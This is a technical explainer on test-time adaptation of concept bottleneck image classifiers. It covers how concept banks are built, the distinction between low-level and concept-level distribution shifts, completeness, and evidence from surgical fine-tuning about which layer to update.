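# Test-time adaptation of concept-based classifiers: updating the concept layer or the final linear layer

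## Concept-based classifiers and how a deployed model is adapted

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes using concepts that people can understand. It first computes a score for each concept, such as "water", "forest" or "stripes", and then combines the scores to choose a class. In the strict form, the concept bottleneck model, the class depends only on the concept scores. Researchers used such concepts, which they called attributes, to identify faces and animals in 2009, but networks that went straight from pixels to class then became more accurate than these methods. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that using concepts need not reduce accuracy much. Their best model sorted bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. It misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs,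 compared with 17.5% for a standard network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 of the papers that followed.

A classifier can lose accuracy on data unlike its training data, such as images taken with a new camera or in fog, or tissue samples from a hospital that stains them differently. One response is test-time adaptation, which updates the deployed model using the new, unlabelled inputs. In a concept-based classifier, the update can change the layer that computes the concept scores or the layer that weighs them, and the choice affects both accuracy and what the concept names mean. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) introduced CONDA, which updates both layers, in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*. They believe it is the first method for this setting.

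### From a photograph to a class

Suppose a classifier has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird" for a photograph x of a bird in front of a stretch of flat grey. The photograph first passes through the backbone, a large network that was trained on a broad mixture of images and then frozen. The backbone outputs the feature vector φ(x), a list of d numbers, none of which a person could interpret individually. A common choice of backbone is CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that map both into a shared space. The value of d is 768 in CLIP's ViT-L/14 version and 512 in BiomedCLIP, a medical relative.

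The concept layer turns the feature vector φ(x) into readable scores. Each concept has a concept vector, which is a direction in the same d-dimensional space, scaled to length one. The concept score is the inner product of the concept vector and the feature vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The score is high when the feature vector points strongly in the concept's direction. The m concept vectors are the rows of a matrix C, called the concept bank, so the product Cφ(x) contains all m scores. According to Choi and colleagues, m is usually in the hundreds.

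The final layer has a weight for every pair of class and concept, in a matrix W, and one constant per class, the bias, in a vector b. The whole model is

f(x) = WCφ(x) + b

and its output is one score for each of the L classes. The highest score decides the prediction.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size | Entries if d = 768, m = 200, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ(x) | feature vector from the frozen backbone | d | 768 |
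| C | concept bank, one concept vector per row | m × d | 153,600 |
| W | final-layer weights, one row per class | L × m | 400 |
| b | biases | L | 2 |

An invented example with only three concepts shows the arithmetic. Suppose the photograph scores 0.9 on "water", 0.1 on "forest" and 0.4 on "sand". The weights for "waterbird" are 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5, with a bias of zero, and the weights for "landbird" are −1.0, 2.0 and 0, with a bias of 0.2. Then "waterbird" gets 1.8 − 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.85, and "landbird" gets −0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.5. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities that add up to one, gives "waterbird" a probability of 91%. This prediction is easy to explain because the water score alone contributed 1.8 points to the "waterbird" score.

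According to Knab and colleagues, this transparency requires the concept scores to contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the class. If the list of concepts is incomplete, either accuracy drops or information about the class leaks through scores named after unrelated concepts.

### Three ways to build a concept bank

The original bottleneck models needed training images annotated for every concept, and such annotations are expensive and rare. Later methods start from a frozen backbone and look for concept directions in its feature space.

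Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, find these directions from example images. For "stripes", they collect images with and without stripes, run both groups through the backbone, and fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The vector perpendicular to this boundary is the concept vector. They used 50 pairs of images per concept, and the images need not come from the classifier's training set. Their banks held 170 concepts for everyday photographs, 112 for birds and 8 for skin lesions.

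When example images are lacking, the output of CLIP's text half for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 83.3% with the bank built from text, 77.7% with the bank built from example images, and 88.8% for the model without a bottleneck. This method is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then keep the bank fixed and train the final layer on labelled source data, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero so that a person has fewer to read.

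*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to propose the concepts. They prompt GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then filter out names longer than 30 characters, names too similar to a class or to another concept, and concepts that hardly occur in the training images. To find a vector for each remaining name, they train the concept layer so that each concept's scores across the training images resemble CLIP's ratings of how well each image matches the name. They drop a concept if this similarity, which has a maximum of 1, stays below 0.45.

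The resulting concept banks ranged from 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 to 4,505 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the final layer kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. The concept names are readable, but they describe the scores only as accurately as CLIP matches words to images, because the method uses no human annotation.

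Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, learn concept vectors without using predefined names. They search for the vectors that maximise completeness, which measures how well a set of concept scores suffices to recover a network's predictions. A second term in the objective pulls each vector towards the image patches that score highest on it and pushes different vectors apart. Each vector should then pick out a coherent group of patches, such as animal heads or grass in the background. The procedure doesn't name these groups, so someone has to look at the patches afterwards and decide what they have in common.

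The concepts in banks built from example images or language-model proposals have readable names from the start, unlike those in the bank of Yeh and colleagues. Using named concepts may lower accuracy. Choi and colleagues built all three kinds of bank on the same backbones and measured their accuracy before any change in the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the unnamed bank reached 83.9%. A bank of the same size from example images reached 66.0%, and the bank from language-model proposals reached 68.4%. On a two-class task with waterbirds and landbirds, all three scored between 97.8% and 98.8%.

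An ordinary linear classifier on the same features can represent any function of the form WCφ(x) + b, yet it reached only 66.7% on CIFAR-100. The gap must therefore come at least partly from the training or the implementation, and not just from what the banks can represent.

Two papers combine these approaches. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from the features of an image classifier's backbone, then uses multimodal language models to summarise and score them. *AnyBottle* (2026) addresses the size of fixed vocabularies. It adds concepts one at a time from an unsupervised pool, each time choosing the one that best explains the bottleneck's current failures, and produces smaller concept banks than earlier annotation-free methods.

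### Correcting a score by hand

Because the class depends only on the concept scores, a person can change the prediction by correcting a score. Suppose someone sees that the flat grey in the bird photograph is wet tarmac and changes the "water" score from 0.9 to 0. The class scores become 0.05 for "waterbird" and 0.4 for "landbird", so the model now predicts "landbird", with a probability of 59%. This correction doesn't change any parameters, so the next photograph with wet tarmac will need it too.

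Koh and colleagues tested such interventions with a simulated expert who knows the true value of every concept. On knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis severity from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, correcting two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, concept scores are unbounded numbers, so there is no obvious value for "present". They used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for present attributes and the 5th percentile for absent ones, and they corrected related attributes, such as all the wing colours, together. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes. They call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike.

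One of the X-ray models got slightly worse when the simulated expert corrected its concept scores. Its training had put so much emphasis on the final grade that the scores no longer matched the clinical concepts. This is the practical reason to care about concept fidelity, which is how closely a concept score tracks the concept it is named after. Correcting the "water" score helps only if that input to the final layer actually represents water.

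People can also make corrections that affect every later prediction. In a user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, participants edited the model by giving feedback on its concepts, and the edits improved performance without any data from the new domain. Test-time adaptation also makes lasting changes, but without a person to identify which concept is causing errors.

### Updating a deployed model without labels

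In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) define fully test-time adaptation as adapting a model using only its parameters and the unlabelled target data it receives after deployment, without the source data it was trained on. Related approaches all assume access to more information. The restriction is practical because a company may distribute a model without its training data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, reprocessing the source data may require too much computation, and predictions are often needed before anyone can collect labels.

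| Approach | Source data | Target data | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | not needed | inputs with labels | in a new round of training |
| Domain adaptation | inputs with labels | inputs only | in joint training on both sets |
| Test-time training | inputs with labels, plus an extra task prepared during source training | inputs only | during use |
| Test-time adaptation | none | inputs only | during use |

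The boundary is not perfectly sharp. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a "source-light" category for methods that keep limited information about the source data, such as statistics of its features. CONDA also keeps such statistics.

Without labels, the method needs some other signal to improve on. The simplest is entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

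H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. For the bird photograph, with natural logarithms, it is 0.30 at the original 91% and 0.68 after the correction by hand, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes the model so that the entropy of its predictions falls. The justification is empirical: on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often correct.

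With a single image, the model could minimise this objective by putting all the probability on whichever class already leads, which would be useless. Tent therefore works on a batch of images at once and adjusts only parameters that all of them share, the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. For each batch, Tent re-estimates the normalisation statistics (means and standard deviations) on the new images, makes its predictions, and then takes one gradient step to lower their entropy. By default, that step benefits only the next batch.

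On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe level of artificial corruption, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of the gain came from the fresh normalisation statistics, which alone cut the error to 17.3%. On a harder change, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. This can happen when the model is confident but wrong. In the wet tarmac example, it wrongly predicted "waterbird" with 91% confidence, and lowering the entropy of that prediction would make it more confident still. Niu and colleagues describe many later methods that filter out unreliable samples or guard against collapse, but they still list reinforcing confident mistakes as a weakness of entropy signals. Other methods, including CONDA, train on pseudo-labels, which are classes predicted by a model and used in place of the missing true ones. These methods inherit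 that model's errors.

Procedures also differ in what happens between batches. With online updating, each batch starts from the parameters that the previous batch left behind. With episodic updating, the parameters go back to their source values every time. Choi and colleagues update online, in batches of 32 to 512 images depending on the dataset, and predict the classes of a batch after adapting to it. Carrying updates over lets evidence build up, but a bad update stays in the model as well. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, identify two dangers when the target data keep changing: the model loses general abilities that it had before deployment, and errors from noisy pseudo-labels compound over time. A reset after each batch limits both, at the cost of throwing away whatever the batch had taught. (The word "online" has a second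 use in this literature, where it means that the data arrive as a stream and "offline" means that the method can go over the whole target set repeatedly.)

### The choice of layer

The normalisation layers that Tent updates are in the feature extractor. In the model f(x) = WCφ(x) + b, the feature extractor is the frozen backbone φ, so the candidates for updating are the concept layer (C) and the final layer (W and b). With 200 concepts, 768 features and two classes, the concept layer has 153,600 adjustable numbers and the final layer has 402. Niu and colleagues recommend the smallest update that captures the expected change in the data, which would favour the final layer if updating it could always capture that change.

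A concept-based classifier can mislabel a bird photograph because its concept scores are wrong or because its final layer weighs correct scores badly. In the picture with wet tarmac, the "water" score is wrong and the weights are reasonable. For a duck in a forest, the scores correctly show no water and plenty of forest, but the weights turn them into "landbird". Knab and colleagues count the ability to tell these two kinds of error apart among the main advantages of a bottleneck. A person can easily do so by looking at the photograph, but an adaptation method has only unlabelled inputs and must choose whether to change the concept layer C, the final layer's W and b, or all of them. The right choice depends on whether the new data differ in appearance, as with noise or blur, or in which concepts occur with which class.

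## Low-level and concept-level shifts, and three ways a model fails

A distribution shift is a difference between the source data and the target data. The published version of *CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A low-level shift, such as noise, blur or pixelation, changes the pixels without changing what the image shows. A concept-level shift changes the content, for example by replacing the water behind a bird with land.

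Their formal definitions rest on two distributions. Running a whole dataset through the backbone and the concept layer produces a set of concept scores for each image, and P_con is the distribution of these scores. Running the scores through the final layer produces class scores, and P_pred is their distribution. For a given model, the definitions are:

- Low-level shift: P_con(target) = P_con(source)
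- Concept-level shift: P_con(target) ≠ P_con(source), but P_pred(target) = P_pred(source)

The final layer always turns the same concept scores into the same class scores, so P_pred also stays the same under a low-level shift. In the 2024 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues add that each target image is a transformed source image with the same class. Class frequencies therefore stay the same, so the scheme doesn't cover a change such as waterbirds rising from half of the photographs to 80%.

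### Three failures

Choi and colleagues identify three ways a concept-based classifier can fail on target data: disturbed scores, misread scores and missing concepts. The earlier bird example, whose final layer counts "water" towards "waterbird" and "forest" towards "landbird", can illustrate all three.

Disturbed scores are concept scores that change although the concepts in the image have not. Suppose a clean photograph of a duck on a lake gets the scores from that example, 0.9 on "water", 0.1 on "forest" and 0.4 on "sand", so "waterbird" wins. If camera noise changes the scores to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, "landbird" wins by 0.8 to −0.1. The final layer's weights are reasonable, but the concept scores it receives are wrong.

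Misread scores are correct concept scores that the final layer turns into the wrong class. For example, the duck in a forest has accurate scores of 0, 0.9 and 0, but "landbird" wins by 2.0 to −1.35 because forests appeared with landbirds in the source data.

The third failure, missing concepts, occurs when the concept bank lacks the information needed to separate the classes. A duck and a sparrow in the same forest both score 0, 0.9 and 0, so any final layer gives them the same class, whatever its weights. The bank needs a concept such as "webbed feet".

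CONDA has one step for each failure. It first adjusts the concept bank C, then adjusts the final layer's W and b, and then adds new concepts.

Disturbed scores can be too low or too high. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He et al., 2025) traces the errors of concept bottleneck models on unfamiliar medical images to scores that are too low for some concepts that would identify the class and too high for some confusing concepts. The noisy lake photograph is an example of the first error, and the wet tarmac that looked like water is an example of the second.

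### Defining a shift by the concepts in the image

Choi and colleagues present disturbed scores as a failure under low-level shift. But if noise changes the distribution of concept scores, the shift no longer meets their definition of "low-level". Taken literally, the definitions leave three possibilities:

| P_con | P_pred | Category |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | low-level shift |
| changed | unchanged | concept-level shift |
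| changed | changed | none |

Slight blur that changes the concept scores but not the predictions belongs in the middle row, so it is a concept-level shift. Noise that disturbs both belongs in the last row, so it is neither kind of shift. Misread scores do not fit the definition of concept-level shift either. Choi and colleagues describe them as a failure under that shift, but the failure is a change in P_pred, which their definition rules out.

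This matters in practice because corruption usually changes a network's internal values. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) attributes the distinctive effects of noise, blur and digital artefacts to changes in low-level image statistics, which alter the activations inside CLIP's image encoder. A concept score is a linear function of the encoder's output, so it will usually change too.

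Choi and colleagues write that disturbed scores violate "the requirement for a low-level shift". This wording suggests that their equations describe how a robust model should respond to a shift, and not what the shift is. The contradiction disappears if the definition refers to the concepts that are truly present. Suppose a careful observer lists the concepts in each image x, and call this list a. With y as the true class, the probability of an image, its concepts and its class is

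p(x, a, y) = p(y) · p(a | y) · p(x | a, y)

and each factor can change separately:

| Factor | Meaning | Name for a change in it |
|---|---|---|
| p(y) | how common each class is | label shift |
| p(a \| y) | which concepts occur with which class | concept-level shift |
| p(x \| a, y) | what images with those concepts look like | low-level shift |

Noise on the photograph of the lake is a low-level shift because the observer would still list "water". If the noise disturbs the model's "water" score, the model has failed to handle the shift.

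*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) also defines shifts by what is in the data. It divides the factors behind an image into causal ones, which determine the class, and non-causal ones, and assumes that only the non-causal ones change. In a bird photograph, noise and background would both be non-causal. This division therefore avoids the contradiction, but it does not separate low-level shifts from concept-level ones, a distinction that matters for choosing which layer to update.

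The revised definition also distinguishes the type of shift from the way the model fails. If landbirds start to appear on wet tarmac, the shift is concept-level, because tarmac is new. But the model may fail through a disturbed score, by mistaking the tarmac for water. Changing the final layer would then address the wrong problem.

One disadvantage of this distinction is that someone has to look at the images to apply it. A deployed model has only the concept scores, and a fall in the "water" score could mean either noisier photographs or fewer lakes. The distinction also depends on which concepts are on the list. A yellow tint is a low-level shift if the list contains only objects, but a concept-level shift if the list includes "yellow".

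### Why equal prediction distributions do not guarantee accuracy

P_pred describes the predictions for a dataset as a whole, without reference to the true classes. It can therefore stay the same while every prediction becomes wrong.

For example, a concept bank might have two concepts, "water" and "webbed feet", each scoring 1 if present and −1 if absent. Half of the birds are waterbirds. The final layer gives "webbed feet" zero weight. Its "waterbird" score equals the "water" score, and its "landbird" score is the negative of that. In the source data, waterbirds are always on water and landbirds always on land. In the target data, the backgrounds are swapped.

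| Image | "Water" | "Webbed feet" | Scores for waterbird, landbird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source waterbird | 1 | 1 | 1, −1 | waterbird |
| Source landbird | −1 | −1 | −1, 1 | landbird |
| Target waterbird | −1 | 1 | −1, 1 | landbird |
| Target landbird | 1 | −1 | 1, −1 | waterbird |

In both datasets, half of the images get the class scores 1 and −1, and half get −1 and 1, so P_pred is identical, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The combinations of concept scores have changed, so this is a concept-level shift by the original definition, and the model passes that definition's test.

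Removing "webbed feet" from the bank makes the problem worse, because half of the images in each dataset then score 1 on "water" and half score −1, which leaves P_con unchanged as well. Under the original definition, swapping every background then counts as a low-level shift.

The example is simpler than real data, but plausible. One of the unadapted models that Choi and colleagues tested on photographs with swapped backgrounds averaged 32% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

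The solution is to compare the datasets class by class. If the class scores of target waterbirds have the same distribution as those of source waterbirds, and likewise for landbirds, the accuracy for each class cannot change. CONDA adjusts the concept bank class by class, so its procedure is stricter than the definitions. Without labels, however, it has to use pseudo-labels to assign images to classes.

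A model can also stay accurate when its prediction distribution changes. If waterbirds rise from 50% to 80% of the photographs, a perfect classifier has to predict "waterbird" more often, so P_pred changes. P_pred also changes if a model stays correct but becomes less confident, because it is a distribution of class scores, not just of the winning classes.

### When a set of concepts is complete

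Choi and colleagues call a concept set complete if some final layer gives the same P_pred for source and target under both kinds of shift. If no such layer exists, the model has missing concepts.

Every concept set counts as complete under the definition as written. If the final layer's weights are all zero, every image gets the same class scores, equal to the biases, so P_pred is the same for any two datasets. Even a bank whose only concept is "stripes" would be complete for classifying birds, and missing concepts could never be the cause of a failure.

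They also explain that completeness implies a mapping from concept scores to labels that covers both domains, which is presumably what they meant. A closer definition would require one final layer to classify both source and target images accurately.

With "water" as the only concept, no single final layer can handle both the original and the swapped backgrounds, because water indicates a waterbird in one dataset and a landbird in the other. A layer with reversed weights would still classify the target data perfectly, so adaptation could succeed with an incomplete bank. But the resulting classifier would treat water as evidence of a landbird and would fail if the old backgrounds returned. Adding "webbed feet" makes the bank complete, since a layer that relies on the feet works on both datasets.

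Yeh and colleagues measure completeness on a scale, using accuracy:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

To find the best accuracy the concept scores allow, they train a small network, with 500 hidden units in their experiments, to turn the scores back into features, then pass those features through the rest of the original model. Suppose the full model is right 98% of the time, the concept scores allow 86%, and chance is 50%. Completeness is then (86 − 50)/(98 − 50), or 0.75. When classes are balanced, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image reaches only chance accuracy, so its completeness is zero.

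In one of their examples, a single missing concept lowers completeness from 1 to 0. Each of m concepts is present in half of the images, independently of the others, and the class depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can therefore only guess the class.

Even then, a concept-based classifier might fail because its final layer is linear. In this odd-or-even task, two concepts give four combinations, and a linear layer can classify at most three of them correctly. A concept set can therefore be complete for a flexible network but inadequate for a classifier with a linear final layer.

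*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses "completeness" to mean how well the concepts can reproduce a model's outputs. This measure is useful for explaining a model, but it can differ from accuracy under a distribution shift. If the original model misclassifies noisy images, concepts that reproduce its outputs will also reproduce its mistakes.

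### Other names for shifts

"Concept-level shift" sounds like "concept shift" and "concept drift", which are older terms with a different meaning. Maharana and colleagues distinguish four shifts by which probabilities change:

| Term | What changes | What stays the same | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | driving in fog or snow after training in clear weather |
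| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | screening for a disease where it is unusually common |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | p(x) | road features that meant "safe" when dry mean "unsafe" when wet |
| Conditional shift | p(x \| y) | p(y) | the class "car" changes from mostly sedans to trucks |

They treat the arrival of entirely new classes separately, as semantic shift.

Authors use these terms differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as other names for concept shift, so "conditional shift" can mean a change in either p(y | x) or p(x | y). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that "concept" in its older sense means the whole function from inputs to outputs that an algorithm learns. In a concept bottleneck model, a concept is a single property, such as "water". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* also notes that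 computer-vision researchers often use a change of concept to mean a change in semantics, that is, in features intrinsic to the object.

A waterbird photographed on land is still a waterbird, so swapping the backgrounds doesn't change the correct label for each image, p(y | x). The swap is a covariate shift, because different images become common, and not a concept shift in the older sense. It is also a conditional shift in the sense of Maharana and colleagues, because the images within each class change while the classes stay as common as before. Adding noise is both kinds of shift too, so these terms don't distinguish a change of background from a change of image quality, as a concept-based classifier needs to do.

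The final layer, however, receives only concept scores, so the same shift can be of a different kind at that layer, depending on which concepts the bank contains. If "water" is the only concept, a high score means "waterbird" in the source data and "landbird" after the swap. The relationship between the score and the correct label has reversed, which is concept shift in the older sense. If the bank also contains "webbed feet", the two scores together still determine the class, and the shift changes only which combinations of scores occur.

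In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) classify shifts under a third scheme, which they developed for choosing which part of an ordinary neural network to retrain. Input-level shifts are image corruptions. In feature-level shifts, the classes stay the same but contain different subgroups, such as different kinds of vegetable. Output-level shifts change how the network's final features relate to the labels. Examples include swapped class labels, where class 0 becomes class 9 and class 1 becomes class 8, and bird photographs in which the background no longer predicts the class.

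Choi and colleagues link their concept layer to input-level shifts and their final layer to output-level shifts, but the match is imperfect. Swapping the labels changes the correct answer for every image, which is concept shift in the older sense. The correct answer stays the same when only the background behind a bird changes. Feature-level shifts have no counterpart in the two-part scheme. If the new vegetables are orange roots instead of green leaves, the concepts that occur with the class have changed, so the shift is concept-level.

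### Five cases

The datasets in the experiments with CONDA cover both kinds of shift. The table classifies them by the concepts truly present.

| Case | Concepts within each class | Appearance of those concepts | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C | mostly unchanged | changed | low-level |
| Waterbirds, backgrounds swapped | changed | similar | concept-level |
| MetaShift, animals on shelves | changed | similar | concept-level |
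| Camelyon17, new hospital | depends on the concept bank | changed | low-level for tissue structure, concept-level for colour |
| Noise and a new background together | changed | changed | both |

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, spread evenly over classes such as airplanes, cats and dogs. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images and 100 test images per class. The versions ending in "-C" apply 15 kinds of corruption to the test images, including noise, blur, snow, fog, contrast changes and JPEG compression. A blurred cat contains the same concepts as a sharp one, so these corruptions are low-level shifts. Snow and fog are harder to classify, because a concept bank could include them as concepts.

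The corruptions come in five levels of severity. Researchers usually use level five, the most severe, but Choi and colleagues used level two because level five made the backbone's predictions too inaccurate to serve as pseudo-labels. Their results therefore apply to mild corruption and are not directly comparable with Tent's results at level five.

For Waterbirds, the two-class bird task, Choi and colleagues use source images in which waterbirds are always on water and landbirds always on land, and 2,897 target images with the backgrounds reversed. This concept-level shift can lead to misread scores. It can also expose missing concepts. The original bank of one model whose explanations they examined had no concepts for parts of a bird. Lee and colleagues use a milder target set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, so the background doesn't help predict the class.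 In the reversed set, a model can do well by learning the opposite association.

In MetaShift's source images, cats appear with a sofa or bed, and dogs with a bench or bike. In the 541 target images, both appear with a shelf. The shift is concept-level, but reversing the weights would not help, because a shelf does not indicate which animal is present. A concept bank that described only furniture and other surroundings would have missing concepts, because the model would need scores that carry information about the animals themselves.

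Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to tell benign tissue from cancer that has spread there. The slides come from five hospitals with different staining methods and equipment. Choi and colleagues use images from three hospitals as the source and 85,054 images from another as the target. Like Lee and colleagues, they compare the change between hospitals to a low-level or input-level shift because they attribute it to differences in lighting.

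That classification suits a bank with concepts such as "irregular glands", which a different stain doesn't change. But one of Choi and colleagues' banks for Camelyon17 consists of colours and textures. If the new hospital's slides really are pinker, a higher score for "pink" is correct, and the shift is concept-level for that concept. A new hospital could also have a different proportion of cancerous slides, which would add a label shift.

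The last case combines noise with a new background. Choi and colleagues created it by adding severe random noise to the MetaShift images of animals on shelves. Their definitions cannot describe this as a mixture, because P_con cannot be both unchanged and changed. The definitions based on the concepts present allow both shifts at once, since the shelf changes p(a | y) and the noise changes p(x | a, y). A classifier may then have both disturbed and misread scores in the same image. The noise also affects the backbone that supplies the pseudo-labels, and every combination of updates Choi and colleagues tried on these images lowered accuracy.

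## Evidence from ordinary networks that the best layer depends on the shift

The idea of choosing which layer to update based on the type of shift comes from research on ordinary neural networks, which have no named concepts. Lee and colleagues developed it by retraining networks one part at a time, a method they call surgical fine-tuning.

They argue from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, according to which the process that generates data consists of separate modules that do not influence one another, like the factors p(y), p(a | y) and p(x | a, y) in the previous section. Many shifts should therefore change only one module.

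A classifier works in the opposite direction, from pixels to class. If its layers roughly reverse the process, the early layers correspond to the step that turns a scene into pixels, and the last layer corresponds to the link between a scene's contents and its class. Updating only the part that corresponds to the changed module should then be enough.

The other layers are left alone because target data are usually scarce. Updating the whole network on a small sample can overfit that sample and overwrite useful knowledge from the source data. Lee and colleagues expect updating more layers to work better when target data are plentiful.

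Each step can fail. A shift can change two modules at once, as with noisy pictures of animals on shelves. The match between modules and layers may also be only approximate. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) found that the middle layers of ResNet-50, a common image network, were the most sensitive to a change of domain, and that the pattern varied with the network and the dataset. This is only indirect evidence against a close match, because the layer most sensitive to a shift need not be the best one to update.

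### Retraining one block at a time

Lee and colleagues trained each network on source data, then updated a single block of layers on a small set of labelled target images while freezing the rest. They compared the result with updating every layer. Most of the networks had three or four blocks, followed by a final linear layer.

| Dataset | Type of shift | Best part to update | Accuracy, best part (%) | Accuracy, all layers (%) |
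|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | input-level | first block | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-C | input-level | first block | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17 | feature-level | middle block | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | feature-level | middle block | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-Flip | output-level | last layer | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | output-level | last layer | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | output-level | last layer | 86.2 | 82.2 |

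Living-17 and Entity-30 change the subgroups within each class, CIFAR-Flip swaps the class labels, and the CelebA task is to classify hair colour in portraits where it is correlated with gender. The best part to update follows the predicted order, but its advantage over updating the whole network ranges from 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip to only 0.4 on Living-17, and the latter is within the margin of error. Lee and colleagues found the best part using extra labelled target images. Attempts to choose it from gradients follow opposite rules. Lee and colleagues favour layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights, while Ambekar, Hasny and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation*, choose the linear layer with the smallest gradient.

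For Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, a CLIP image encoder was adapted using 100 labelled images from the new hospital. Updating the embedding layer, which comes first, worked best, but the size of its advantage depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates.

| Layers updated | Accuracy with SGD (%) | Accuracy with AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 |
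| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| All layers | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 |

SGD is plain stochastic gradient descent, and AdamW also adapts the step size for each weight. Lee and colleagues used the same optimiser for source training and adaptation, so the AdamW model already scored 96.2% before it was tuned on data from the new hospital. This left little room for improvement, and the embedding layer's lead over the last layer shrank from 5.5 points with SGD to 0.2 with AdamW. The choice of layer mattered much more for the SGD model, which had transferred badly.

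In another experiment, they added noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network and then retrained each part in turn. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Noise added to | First block retrained | Second block retrained | Third block retrained | Last layer retrained | All retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 33.7 | 87.8 |
| Second block | 27.7 | 92.6 | 59.7 | 34.8 | 91.9 |
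| Third block | 27.2 | 46.6 | 92.1 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 37.4 | 61.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part worked well every time, and retraining the last layer could not make up for damage to the first block. But retraining the third block compensated for a noisy last layer as well as retraining the last layer itself did. The experimenters put the damage inside the network, so these results support repairing damage where it occurs, but they don't show that a real shift acts like damage to one block.

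### Two propositions and a theorem

Lee and colleagues also proved that the choice of layer can matter in a small network with two layers,

f(x) = vᵀ ReLU(Bx)

where the matrix B is the first layer, the vector v is the last layer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network predicts a number and fits the source data perfectly.

Proposition 1 assumes that a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A and leaves the correct output unchanged. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels the corruption, so updating the first layer can always bring the target error to zero. Updating the last layer may not be enough. For example, if the hidden values were all positive on the source data and the corruption reverses the sign of every input, the hidden values all become negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and the output is zero whatever v is. Lee and colleagues count brightness changes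 and Gaussian blur as invertible corruptions. Pixelation has no inverse because it destroys information, so the proposition does not cover it.

Proposition 2 covers changed outputs. The inputs stay the same, and every correct output is multiplied by a number t. Multiplying v by t solves the problem. Updating B may not, for example if t = −1 and all the entries of v are positive. The correct outputs are then negative, but adding up non-negative hidden values with positive weights can never give a negative number. (The main text of the paper misprints this result, with the lowest possible error equal to zero. The appendix correctly has it greater than zero.)

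The propositions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The two impossible cases also depend on ReLU, which a concept-based classifier does not have between its concept layer and final layer.

Theorem 1 concerns forgetting in a linear network without ReLU, and assumes that the correct output is the same linear function of the input in the source and target data. The source inputs vary in d_src directions. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and the other half vary in d_orth directions orthogonal to the source directions. Given n labelled target examples, training only the first layer reaches zero error on the whole target distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, while training both layers never does.

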